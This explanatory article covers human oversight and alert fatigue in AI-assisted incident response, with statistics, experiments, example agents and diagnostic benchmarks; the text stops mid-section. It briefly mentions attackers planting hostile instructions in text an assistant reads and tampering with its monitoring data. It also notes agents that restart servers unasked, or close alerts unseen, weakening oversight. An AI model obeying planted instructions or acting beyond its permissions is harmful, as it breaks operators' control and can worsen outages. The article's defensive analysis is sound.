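# Human oversight and alert fatigue in AI-assisted operations and incident response

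## How alerts reach operators and where AI assistants come in

Software constantly measures online services and computer networks. When a measurement looks wrong, the software sends an *alert* to an *operator*, a person who works out whether there is a problem and, if so, fixes it. AI systems now help with this work. An *assistant* here is an AI system that collects the monitoring data about an alert and suggests a cause or a fix. Engineers call it an *agent* when it chooses its own steps and uses tools. Some assistants only read the data, while others close alerts or change the running system themselves. Human oversight is the ability of people to check, correct and stop what these systems do.

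Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that enterprises receive more than 3,000 security alerts a day, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. Teams turn to AI assistants because they don't have time to look at every alert, which also leaves them little time to check the assistants' work.

### Watching a running system

An online shop runs on many separate programs, called services, that send requests to one another. Operators watch these services through three kinds of data. A *metric* is a measurement that software records as a series over time, such as memory in use or requests per second, according to the *Glossary* of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such data. A *log record* is a note that a program writes as it runs, with a timestamp and a severity. A *trace* links everything that one action sets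 off. In OpenTelemetry's example, someone presses a button on a website, and the trace contains each call that the services behind it then make. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual problems with this data: teams keep only a sample of traces, some logs go missing, and the clocks on different machines disagree.

Nobody can watch the graphs all day, so teams write rules that send an alert when, for example, more than 1% of checkout requests take over two seconds for five minutes. The threshold often comes from a *service level objective*, the standard of service the team has committed to keep. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running services, sorts alerts into tickets in a queue, emails, and *pages*, which interrupt whoever is on duty, even if they are asleep. The chapter recommends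 pages only for urgent problems that a person can act on, because people who get too many start to skim them. For any service with users, it also recommends measuring at least latency (how long requests take), traffic, errors and saturation (how full the system is).

Google also prefers to page on symptoms, such as a website that is slow for customers, rather than causes, such as a busy processor that may be slowing it. Crume, Cepoi and colleagues explain in Google's *Incident Management Guide* that alerts on a system's internals match poorly with harm to users and break easily when the software changes. They make an exception for hard limits, such as a quota about to run out, because a system can go from no failures to total failure when it hits one. The advice is sound, but a page on a symptom goes off where the harm shows, which may be several services away from the fault.

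Security monitoring works the same way but uses different data, such as logins, programs starting on laptops, and connections leaving the network. Much of this data goes into a central store called a SIEM (security information and event management system), which applies rules to detect signs of attack. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the security teams surveyed said that alerts from security software on individual computers trigger a response, 78% named automated SIEM alerts, and 77% named reports from users.

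### The people who respond

An *on-call engineer* takes turns with colleagues to be reachable for a service their team runs. A *security analyst* works in a security operations centre (SOC), usually on a queue of alerts from across an organisation, and so knows less about each system. Both begin with *triage*, which means deciding whether an alert is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. Many alerts end there. Others turn out to belong to an *incident*, a period in which a service is failing, under attack or credibly at risk of failing, and people must respond. Google's *Managing Incidents* advises declaring an incident if the fix needs a second team, customers can see the outage, or an hour of concentrated work has not solved the problem.

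The Google chapter shows why a larger incident needs an *incident commander* by describing two versions of the same outage. In the bad version, datacentres fail one after another, and the on-call engineer, Mary, is too busy debugging to tell anyone what she is doing. Her colleague Malcolm hears about the trouble second-hand and deploys his own fix, and the servers restart with his change and crash. In the good version, Mary asks Sabrina to take command when the second alert arrives. Sabrina keeps the written record, assigns tasks and keeps the managers informed while Mary continues the technical work. Only the operations group may change the system during an incident. This rule matters for AI agents because an agent that restarts servers on its own initiative while people are working can make the outage worse, as Malcolm did.

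### A payment release that goes wrong

Zhao and colleagues describe an incident that involves most of the difficulties. The chain of events below comes from their account, but the clock times, the figures and the early warning are illustrative.

At 14:00 the payment team of an online shop deploys a new release that caches objects, keeping them in memory for quick access, but never removes them. By 14:25 the payment service is using 80% of its memory, and a low-priority alert goes to the team's ticket queue, where similar alerts have proved harmless. As memory runs short, the program repeatedly pauses to look for space it can free, and payment calls wait during each pause.

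The checkout service calls the payment service whenever a customer places an order. If it gets no answer in two seconds, it tries again up to twice more in case a message was lost. The payment service is already short of capacity, and these retries make the shortage worse by sending it up to three times its normal traffic. At 14:45 too many checkout requests are over the limit, and the page goes to the checkout team's on-call engineer, even though the problem did not start in the checkout service.

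The *symptom* is the slow checkout, the *impact* is the orders that customers abandon, and the *cause* is the payment release with its unlimited cache. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an operator could have acted, which here is the release rather than the pauses or retries that followed from it. Google notes that these labels also depend on the operator's role, so slow payment calls are a cause to the checkout engineer but a symptom to the payment team. An incident can have several root causes, each worth repairing, and a postmortem might well include the retry setting as another.

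| Stage | What people have to settle | In the payment incident |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is the service behaving abnormally? | Checkout is too slow, and a page goes out at 14:45 |
| Triage | Is it real, how serious is it, and whose is it? | Real and costly; it starts with the checkout team |
| Diagnosis | What is producing the failure? | Traces lead to payment, where memory has climbed since 14:00 |
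| Remediation | What action will end it? | Undo the release (a *rollback*) |
| Recovery | Is it over? | Checkout is back within its target and the backlog has cleared |
| Postmortem | What should change? | Limit the cache, limit the retries, review the memory alert |

*Remediation* is any action meant to end an incident. A restart is tempting here, but it only helps temporarily. It empties the memory, so checkout speeds up and the alert clears, but the memory fills again because the faulty release is still running. The *postmortem*, a written review, should start as soon as the incident is resolved. Crume and colleagues insist that it be blameless, meaning that the writers assume everyone involved meant well and look for faults in systems, procedures and training.

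### Accidents and adversaries

Security teams go through much the same stages under other names. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups the work into detecting, responding and recovering. It distinguishes an *event*, anything observable, such as a login attempt, from an *incident*, which actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or breaks the law or the organisation's security rules. Deciding whether an event is an incident often takes further analysis, which is the analyst's daily work.

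The main difference is that an intruder, unlike a fault in the payment cache, may do everything possible to escape notice by looking like an ordinary employee. *Reliability, Security, and AI Risk*, a set of notes on an information-security textbook, gives the example of an electronic lock that stays open when it fails. This is the safe choice if the danger is an accident, but a poor one if a burglar can cause the failure. Similarly, a quiet dashboard is decent evidence that a service is healthy but much weaker evidence that a network has no intruder in it. Adversaries can also target the AI assistant. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes threats that include tampered monitoring data and hostile instructions planted in text that an AI system will read.

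Security incidents tend to involve more people and last longer. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery often takes weeks or months, and that lawyers, press officers and outside contractors may all be involved in the response. Senior leaders may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service. But the first minutes of both kinds of incident can look identical. The flood of retries in the payment incident would resemble an attack meant to overwhelm a service with requests, and the people who could tell the difference may work in separate teams. Only 24% of Crowley's respondents reported fully integrated dashboards and shared workflows between security and IT operations.

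### Four points of entry for an assistant

An AI assistant can filter alerts, diagnose problems, recommend actions, or take them itself. A single product may do all four, but people need to supervise each differently.

*Filtering* happens before an operator sees anything. The assistant groups related alerts, ranks them, adds background or closes those it judges harmless. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe a cautious version at Google that intercepts an alert, spends about two minutes querying monitoring data, logs and recent changes, and attaches what it finds with links to the sources. It has *read-only access*, so it can look at systems but not change them. A filter that closes alerts carries a different risk. If one had closed the 14:25 memory warning as routine, nobody would have known there was a decision to question. To oversee a filter, people need to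 regularly examine a sample of the alerts it set aside, because otherwise they will not find its mistakes until something breaks.

In *diagnosis*, the assistant proposes a cause. Google's diagnostic tool gives the on-call engineer a single lead on the likely cause and steps for verifying it. A good diagnosis of the payment incident would trace the problem from checkout to payment and then to the 14:00 release, instead of stopping at checkout, where the alert is. Oversight here means that the operator can follow the claim back to the data and looks for another explanation before accepting it.

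*Recommending* an action is a separate task from diagnosis, because knowing the cause does not settle what to do about it. More memory, a restart and a rollback would all relieve the payment service for a while, but only the rollback would remove the fault. However, Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when many changes go out in quick succession, undoing one release may also remove security patches made since. Overseeing a recommendation means that someone with the knowledge and time to refuse it judges the action itself as well as the diagnosis.

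*Acting* requires *write access*, permission to change systems. Google's agent, AI Operator, fixes minor incidents on its own but needs a person's approval for critical operations, an arrangement called an *approval gate*. After a fix, it waits for a set period, then stops if the alert has cleared or investigates again if it hasn't. The payment incident shows a weakness in this test, because a restart would clear the alert and the agent would stop if its wait ended before the memory filled up again. When nobody approves each step, people oversee the agent by setting limits beforehand, keeping the ability to halt or undo its actions, and reviewing them afterwards.

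Research supports some of the four uses better than others. Bilal and colleagues find comparatively strong evidence for assistants that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for those that make changes. Only two of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited had write access.

### How common assistants are in late 2026

The better figures concern security and come from SANS, a training institute that does not sell assistants, although technology vendors sponsor its surveys. In Crowley's June 2026 survey of 444 security staff, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% used them outside one, often with no agreed way of validating the results. "AI or machine learning" also covers older detection software, so 79% is best read as an upper limit for assistants of the kind described here. A separate poll of 536 practitioners,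 which SANS (2026) published in July, suggests that most of this use is at an early stage. In that poll, 27% called their deployment mature, and 63% reported significant shortcomings of AI in detecting and responding to threats, up from 45% a year before.

The available numbers for reliability teams come from a vendor, NeuBird AI (2026), which markets an agent for incident work. It surveyed 1,039 operations professionals in February and found that 74% of executives said their organisations were actively using AI on problems with alerts and outages, compared with 39% of engineers. The company has an interest in high figures, but that hardly explains the gap; executives may be counting tools that their engineers seldom use. In December NeuBird launched a product that makes its agent the incident commander, Sabrina's role in Google's story, and calls people in when the agent needs their judgement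 (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*).

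## What noisy alerts do to human judgement

Detection software can be very accurate and still produce alerts that are almost all false when malicious events are rare. Suppose a company's systems generate 1,000,000 events a day, 100 of them malicious, and the software flags 99% of the malicious events and 1% of the harmless ones. The operators get 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so someone who opens an alert at random has about a 1% chance of finding an attack.

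In this example, *recall*, the fraction of real problems that the software flags, is 99%. *Precision*, the fraction of alerts that are real, is about 1%. The *false positive rate*, the fraction of harmless events that raise an alert, is 1%, and the *false alarm share*, the fraction of alerts that are false, is 99%. Researchers call both of these the "false alarm rate", so a claimed rate of 1% can mean that 99% of alerts are real or, as in this example, that only about 1% are.

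### The arithmetic of rare attacks

If *b* is the fraction of events that are malicious, then

precision = (*b* × recall) ÷ (*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate).

Half the alerts are real only when the two terms in the denominator are equal. With the numbers above, that requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of the earlier rate.

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
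|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

Better recall hardly helps, since perfect recall would add only one true alert. Axelsson (2000) made this argument about software that detects break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is the common habit of judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare its target is. Axelsson imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers produce more harmless records.

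In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, from 2018 to 2022. The centre's monitoring software produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a security team of nine, although from 2020 a router handled some of them automatically. Only about 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack.

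Even that figure overstates how useful the alerts are, because a single attack can trigger many of them. One break-in through a badly configured database set off about 1,100 alerts, nearly all of the same kind. The team confirmed 11 successful attacks in the period, or one every four or five months, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of those. An analyst at the centre could easily go three months without seeing a real compromise, although the centre runs an unusually open network for researchers, so a bank's figures would differ.

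### What analysts mean by a false alert

Many alerts that turn out not to matter come from software working as intended. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and then interviewed 21 at seven operations centres. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of false alarms at a single centre. The researchers asked what "false" meant and found that most such alerts were *benign triggers*, in which the rule matched what its writer intended but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale raised an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts malicious commands into a database, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a table of data.

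Yang and colleagues attributed 49% of the alerts in Illinois to benign triggers and at least another 27% to real attacks that failed. The distinction between false alerts and correct but unhelpful ones may also explain an apparent contradiction in the research. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 people in security operations for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. To the surprise of later researchers, the interviewees did not regard false positives as a major problem. Analysts who think the tool was right to flag something may not call the alert false, even if it was of little use.

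More accurate detection won't get rid of benign triggers. To recognize one, someone has to know that the customer sells tables, or that the networking team installed a new scanner last night. The early memory warning in the payment incident was similar, in that the rule worked and past experience suggested that nobody needed to act.

### Ability to discriminate and willingness to respond

An operator who ignores more alerts may have become worse at telling real ones from harmless ones, or may want more evidence before acting. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes these two explanations. Tanner and Swets (1954) developed it in *A decision-making theory of visual detection* to describe how people spot a faint light against a uniform background, borrowing from statistics and the engineering of electronic detectors.

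Signal detection theory treats each observation as a quantity of evidence. Real signals produce more evidence on average than noise does, but the two ranges overlap, so no rule can be right every time. The observer picks a threshold and says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it. The observer's ability to tell signals from noise, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from behaviour as *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the fraction of signals the observer catches, *F* is the fraction of noise the observer mistakes for a signal, and *z* converts each fraction into a position on the bell curve.

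An analyst with a *d′* of 2 and a threshold halfway between the averages catches 84% of real attacks and wrongly escalates 16% of harmless alerts. If the analyst raises the threshold by one standard deviation, they wrongly escalate only 2% of harmless alerts but catch just 50% of attacks. A manager would see a large fall in detection even though *d′* is still 2.

The best threshold depends on how common real problems are and what each kind of mistake costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, the observer should say "yes" when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a real problem as from a harmless one, where

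β = (harmless cases ÷ real cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

When 99 alerts in 100 are harmless and both mistakes are equally bad, β is 99, so the operator should dismiss all but the most blatant cases. If missing an attack is 99 times as bad as wasting an investigation, β falls to 1. *The human use of information* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) describes two experiments in which observers tended towards the behaviour that maximised their expected gain. Some of what managers call alert fatigue may therefore be a reasonable response to a queue full of false alarms, particularly if the organisation rewards analysts for closing tickets quickly.

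### Crying wolf

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran laboratory experiments on how earlier false alarms affected people's fear and their readiness to protect themselves. Participants received warnings of an electric shock in three stages, and in some versions they had three minutes to take protective action. *Cry Wolf* (1984), his book on these experiments, calls the loss of credibility after a cancelled threat the *false alarm effect*.

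People who lose some trust in alarms may still respond to some of them. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same fraction of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called *probability matching*. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

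Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they are true, is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who always responds is right 75% of the time, but someone who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If 25% are true, matching catches only a quarter of the real problems, so it is unsuitable for anyone who considers a miss serious.

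Operators can respond better to unreliable alarms when they are able to check them. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, review earlier studies in which people facing unreliable alarms investigated more often, and took longer, if they had the means to check, but tended to accept or ignore every alarm if they lacked the information to do so. This is a good reason to attach the underlying data to an alert, although checking takes time even when distrust leads operators to investigate as they should.

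### Distrust, overload and tiredness

In 2013 attackers broke into the American retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, newly installed software detected the malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where the team took no action. The Minneapolis team may have disbelieved the alarm, had no time for it, or been too worn out to see its importance. Each of these would call for a different remedy, although the story is often told as a warning about alert fatigue.

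Distrust leads operators to discount alerts they have seen. It is the opposite error to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Higher precision should reduce distrust, as should giving operators evidence they can check quickly.

Overload occurs when there are more alerts than people can examine, even if every alert is true. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cites an observation from industrial control rooms in 1972 that when seven alarms came up together, a skilled operator never appeared to use more than four and often used only one. The operator had learned to follow the most likely explanation and check a few readings, and didn't distrust the other alarms. Reducing overload requires fewer alerts or more people, which is the main argument for letting AI filter the queue.

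As analysts tire over a shift, they make worse decisions about similar alerts. Teams can reduce this tiredness with shorter shifts and more varied work, even if the queue stays the same. There is little evidence from security work, and some of it is commercial. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) describes analysts writing sloppier notes and skipping steps as a shift goes on, but it reports a study built around a vendor's product, Dropzone AI.

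Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define a team as having alert fatigue when one or more of three measures exceeds what the team can tolerate: the fraction of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the analysts' own false positive rate, and the fall in their accuracy since the start of the shift. Few teams measure this fall in accuracy. The survey also describes analysts coping by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity, or relying too heavily on the tool's severity score. A suppression rule written during an overload keeps hiding alerts after the queue has shortened.

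### The Wilmington experiment

When Axelsson wrote, no experiment had tested how false alarms affect people who monitor computer security. Layman and Roden ran one of the few direct tests since, at the University of North Carolina Wilmington in autumn 2019. They recruited 52 volunteers from computing mailing lists, the university's security office and two security courses. The volunteers played junior analysts who had to either escalate an alarm to a senior colleague or dismiss it.

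Every alarm concerned "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. An account used in Seattle and then in Moscow 1.75 hours later looks stolen. The same pattern is harmless if the user is on a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in another city. Participants saw the number of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider, the time between logins and the estimated chance that the user was on a VPN. A playbook gave typical travel times and advice on judging each case.

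The researchers randomly assigned people to a queue in which either 50% or 86% of the alarms were false. Participants didn't know which queue they had and never learned whether their answers were right. Each person judged 50 alarms, plus two more that served as attention checks. One person failed the attention check, leaving 51 people in the analysis.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
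| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| True and false alarms in the queue | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Recall, median (mean) | 0.83 (0.78) | 0.86 (0.69) |
| Precision, median (mean) | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.33 (0.42) |
| Minutes to finish, median | 13.4 | 18.8 |
| Fraction of all decisions correct, mean | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The group with more false alarms had much lower precision and took about 40% longer. Both differences were statistically significant, while the difference in recall was not. Layman and Roden concluded that cutting the false alarm share to 50% would make analysts substantially more accurate.

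However, precision depends on the mix of alarms as well as on the person judging them. The average member of the 50% group escalated 78% of the true alarms with a precision of 0.80. That is 19.5 true alarms and about 5 false ones, or roughly 20% of the false alarms. If the same person escalated true and false alarms at the same rates in the other queue, which had 7 true and 43 false alarms, they would escalate 5.5 true and 8.4 false ones. Their precision would fall to 0.39 even though their judgement had not changed. Estimating the error rate on false alarms from the group's overall correctness instead of its precision gives 28%, and a predicted precision of 0.31 in the other queue.

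The 86% group's actual precision had a mean of 0.42 and a median of 0.33, which is about what this calculation predicts. Judging by overall correctness, the group wrongly escalated about 23% of its false alarms, slightly less than the 28% in the other group. These figures are rough because they treat each group's averages as if they described one person. But they suggest that poorer judgement explains little of the fall in precision, as does the nearly identical overall correctness of the two groups. The extra false escalations still waste senior analysts' time.

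People spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alarm in the noisier queue and 15.6 in the other, a difference that is harder to dismiss. Distrust may have made them check more carefully, or they may have seen too few true alarms to learn what one looked like. False alarms might also take longer to judge. To explain the whole difference, they would have to take about 24 seconds and true ones about 7.5. Layman and Roden did not compare times for true and false alarms, but they published their data, so someone could check.

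The experiment therefore can neither support nor refute the claim that noisy queues wear down people's judgement. Most people finished in under 20 minutes, far less than a shift. Reported workload and frustration did not differ significantly between the groups. The recall result is also weak evidence that noise doesn't harm detection, because the noisier queue had only seven true alarms, so each missed alarm lowered a participant's recall by 14 percentage points.

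### When real attacks are rarer

Studies with rarer attacks are more concerning. Layman and Roden describe an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018) in which people looked for malicious emails. People got worse at detecting these emails as they became rarer, with a clear drop when only 1% were malicious. This is a fall in recall, which a change in the mix of emails cannot cause by arithmetic alone. However, people may have required stronger evidence before flagging an email, rather than become worse at telling malicious emails from legitimate ones.

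An experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), also summarised by Layman and Roden, comes closer to showing a loss of ability. One group trained on alarms that were 52% real threats, and another on alarms that were 12% real threats. Both then judged a set with 32% real threats. The group that had trained with more threats caught a larger fraction of the threats in this set and also raised fewer false alarms. A change in the threshold for reporting a threat would have improved one of these at the expense of the other. The most likely explanation is that people who rarely see an attack have little chance to learn what one looks like.

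This suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on reducing the number of alerts. Teams could mix known past attacks into training queues and tell analysts afterwards what they missed. The need may be greater than these experiments indicate, because even a 1% share of real attacks is a hundred times the 0.01% of alerts that Yang and colleagues linked to successful attacks.

### Judgement on real queues

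Experienced analysts can disagree widely about the same alerts. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) gave three analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company the same 2,000 past alerts. One escalated 62% of them, another 17% and the third 24%. Their average *kappa*, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what you'd expect by chance, was −0.02.

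Haste is a more plausible explanation for this than noise, since about half of the alerts in the set were real threats according to earlier analysts' verdicts. Sessions lasted about 45 minutes, which allows less than a second and a half per alert, so people must have judged many of them in bulk. The analysts may also have disagreed about what deserved escalation, since one had a precision of 0.14 in a queue where random choices would have scored about 0.50. According to Kersten (2023), front-line analysts usually learn their employer's tools and procedures rather than a method for weighing evidence, which can also lead to large differences in accuracy.

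Correct decisions can hide weak reasoning too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own operations centre in Europe. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was real in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain well. At least four of the six cases had harmless causes, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. When most alarms are harmless, a high rate of correct decisions is weak evidence that an analyst can recognise an attack.

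### How many alerts a person can handle

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have set limits on alarms for decades. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2 lists about 150 alarms a day per operating position as very likely acceptable and about 300 as the maximum manageable. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

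At the lower daily figure, even 24,000 alerts a day at the supercomputing centre would require 160 desks staffed around the clock. The comparison is a little unfair, because a control-room alarm should always require a prompt response, while many security alerts are leads that can wait or that software can group together. Security teams may find this definition of an alarm more useful than the daily figure, because under it most of their alerts would no longer interrupt anyone, much as under Google's rule for pages.

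Other industries should not borrow the refiners' assumptions about people either. Engineers often count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection that fails one time in ten. Atkinson (2015) argues in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* that they usually do this without any real justification. An organisation that counts "an analyst reviews it" as a safeguard should measure how often the review catches a problem.

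Figures on how many alerts go unexamined come mostly from surveys or marketing. Fuchs cites a 2025 SANS survey in which two-thirds of security teams could not keep pace with their alerts. According to an article in The Hacker News (2026), about 60% of alerts go unreviewed even at companies that monitor networks for others. That figure comes from a vendor, in a piece arguing that human analysts can't keep up, so it needs independent support. Neither figure shows how many of the unexamined alerts mattered, or whether teams left them deliberately.

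The load grew in autumn 2026, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind.

When attacks increase, the amount of work grows much faster than the number of alerts. If malicious events in the opening example rise fivefold, from 100 to 500 a day, the total number of alerts grows by only 4%, and precision improves from 1% to almost 5%. But if a false alert takes a minute to dismiss and a true one takes an hour to investigate, the daily work rises from about 266 hours to 662. A team that tracks only the length of its queue would hardly notice until investigations began to pile up. Faster attackers also leave the team less time to reach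 each alert.

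## How an assistant turns monitoring data into a diagnosis and a proposed fix

An assistant can start investigating as soon as an alert arrives. The assistants in this section combine a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools that look up monitoring data. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) describe one in detail in *ARGUS*. They developed it with a company that runs its services on Kubernetes, a system that starts and restarts programs across many machines. The assistant uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

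### From alert to brief

When an alert appears in the team's Slack channel, a small program adds it to a queue for ARGUS, which handles one alert at a time. This works for occasional alerts, but one failure often sets off many, and the important one may have to wait behind the others. ARGUS also starts each investigation from the alert, so in the payment incident it would start at checkout, one service away from the fault.

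ARGUS then collects background for the model. It matches keywords to find up to three *runbooks*, which are written instructions for handling a type of alert. It also looks for up to three past incidents with a similar description, and adds notes on particular subsystems when the alert concerns them. If a search finds nothing, ARGUS includes that fact in the background, which makes the model less likely to invent something. Matching past incidents goes wrong when two incidents look alike but have different causes. Senja and colleagues set a cautious similarity threshold because Kubernetes alerts share so much vocabulary and one bad match could do a lot of harm in a store of only ten past incidents.

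The model investigates in a loop, requesting a query, reading the result and deciding what to look up next. It has to cite evidence for each claim and write "Unknown" where it has none. A limit on the number of queries prevents endless searching. The tools have read-only access and connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software.

The model can find only what its tools can reach. In one real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that Kubernetes could not fetch a program's *image*, the packaged copy that Kubernetes runs. An automatic clean-up rule in Amazon's cloud had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no tool for looking there. An engineer could not tell from its report that the explanation was incomplete.

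When the model submits a report, a check tests whether it has gathered enough kinds of evidence. For a program that keeps crashing, the model must have retrieved the program's state and logs. For most other problems with a program, it needs the state and one confirming sign from logs, metrics or events. If something is missing, the check rejects the report and the model continues investigating. The check prevents answers based on the alert alone, but it does not test whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In the payment incident, a report that identified checkout as the cause could pass if the model had retrieved the checkout service's state and its log of slow requests. An investigation can also end without passing the check, for example when the model runs out of queries.

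ARGUS posts the result, which Senja and colleagues call a brief, as a reply under the original alert. The brief gives the severity, the cause, the evidence with its sources, a numbered list of fixes and a confidence label that ordinary software calculates without using the model. A record of successful and failed queries comes last and is collapsed by default, so a reader in a hurry could easily miss the failed ones. Of the six on-call engineers who reviewed the briefs, four found them too dense to read during an incident, and one habitually scrolled down to the summary first.

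The researchers tested ARGUS by causing ten faults in a test system, once each. They report that it named the right cause every time, although they scored two of the ten diagnoses as only partly correct. Three of the faults raised the same alert for different reasons: an image version that did not exist, a health check written to always fail, and a command with a size suffix that the program didn't accept. ARGUS told them apart, so it was using more than the alert's name. Of its 82 queries, 75 succeeded, and the other seven failed because of missing permissions or credentials.

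The ten-out-of-ten result is encouraging, but most of these faults were configuration mistakes, which tend to leave a clear trace in Kubernetes's records. A fault is harder to diagnose when memory fills slowly and the symptom is a delay in another service, as in the payment incident.

### A production system at Amazon

Somarouthu, in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that investigates alarms on the live service behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. This is the maker's own account, and the agent runs on the product the company sells. The account gives no figure for how often the agent is right.

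At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's answers were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, which is fast for the middle of the night. However, the diagnosis left two possible causes, a software bug or a problem with scaling capacity, and the on-call engineer had to decide whether to escalate the problem or address the bug.

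The Kiro agent differs from ARGUS in a few ways. It starts a separate session for each ticket, so alerts don't wait behind one another. It has 107 playbooks but loads only an index of them until a ticket matches one, because the team found that loading them all at once stopped working at about the tenth playbook. The agent must also test and rule out rival explanations before it states a conclusion. Somarouthu says this rule helped more than any model upgrade. Only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity, and 96.9% of the agent's tool calls just read data.

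In one case, an alarm seemed to indicate a capacity shortage affecting a whole model. The agent matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. This finding led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another system. An engineer could have done the same analysis, but probably not across dozens of accounts on a weekend night.

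The agent's speed also lets mistakes spread. One outdated line in a reference document affected several tickets before a person noticed, and the team now corrects any document that has misled the agent. At about 250 investigations a month, an error in a playbook can affect many more incidents than an error in one engineer's memory.

### How often the diagnosis is right

Scores on larger tests are lower than ARGUS's ten out of ten. One of the first, OpenRCA, contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems and more than 68 gigabytes of monitoring data. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the best early score, 11.34%, according to Budichenko's *AI Agents for Incident Response*.

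That figure is now out of date, but OpenRCA is still difficult. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) ran the benchmark's original agent with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and it solved 11% to 29% of cases, depending on the dataset. They cite a more elaborate system, RCAFlow, that solved 34% to 47% with the help of rules for handling particular faults. A case counts as solved only if every requested detail is right. Those details can include the faulty component, the reason for the fault and its starting time to within a minute.

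In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test that also examines how the agent got its answer. They caused 754 faults of 57 types in two demonstration applications, OnlineBoutique (a shop with 11 services) and TrainTicket (a booking system with 41). After confirming that each fault had taken effect, they saved the results that 12 diagnostic tools would return, so each agent chooses its own queries but all agents investigate the same incident. *Joint accuracy* is the fraction of cases in which the agent names both the faulty component and the type of fault.

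Among eleven models, GLM-5.1 had the highest joint accuracy on OnlineBoutique (0.78), and GPT-5 had the highest on TrainTicket (0.68). The eleven models averaged 0.59 on OnlineBoutique and 0.49 on TrainTicket. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and allowed it more queries. It scored 0.86 on OnlineBoutique and 0.67 on TrainTicket. All eleven models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, so current systems may well do better.

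The averages hide large differences between easy and hard faults:

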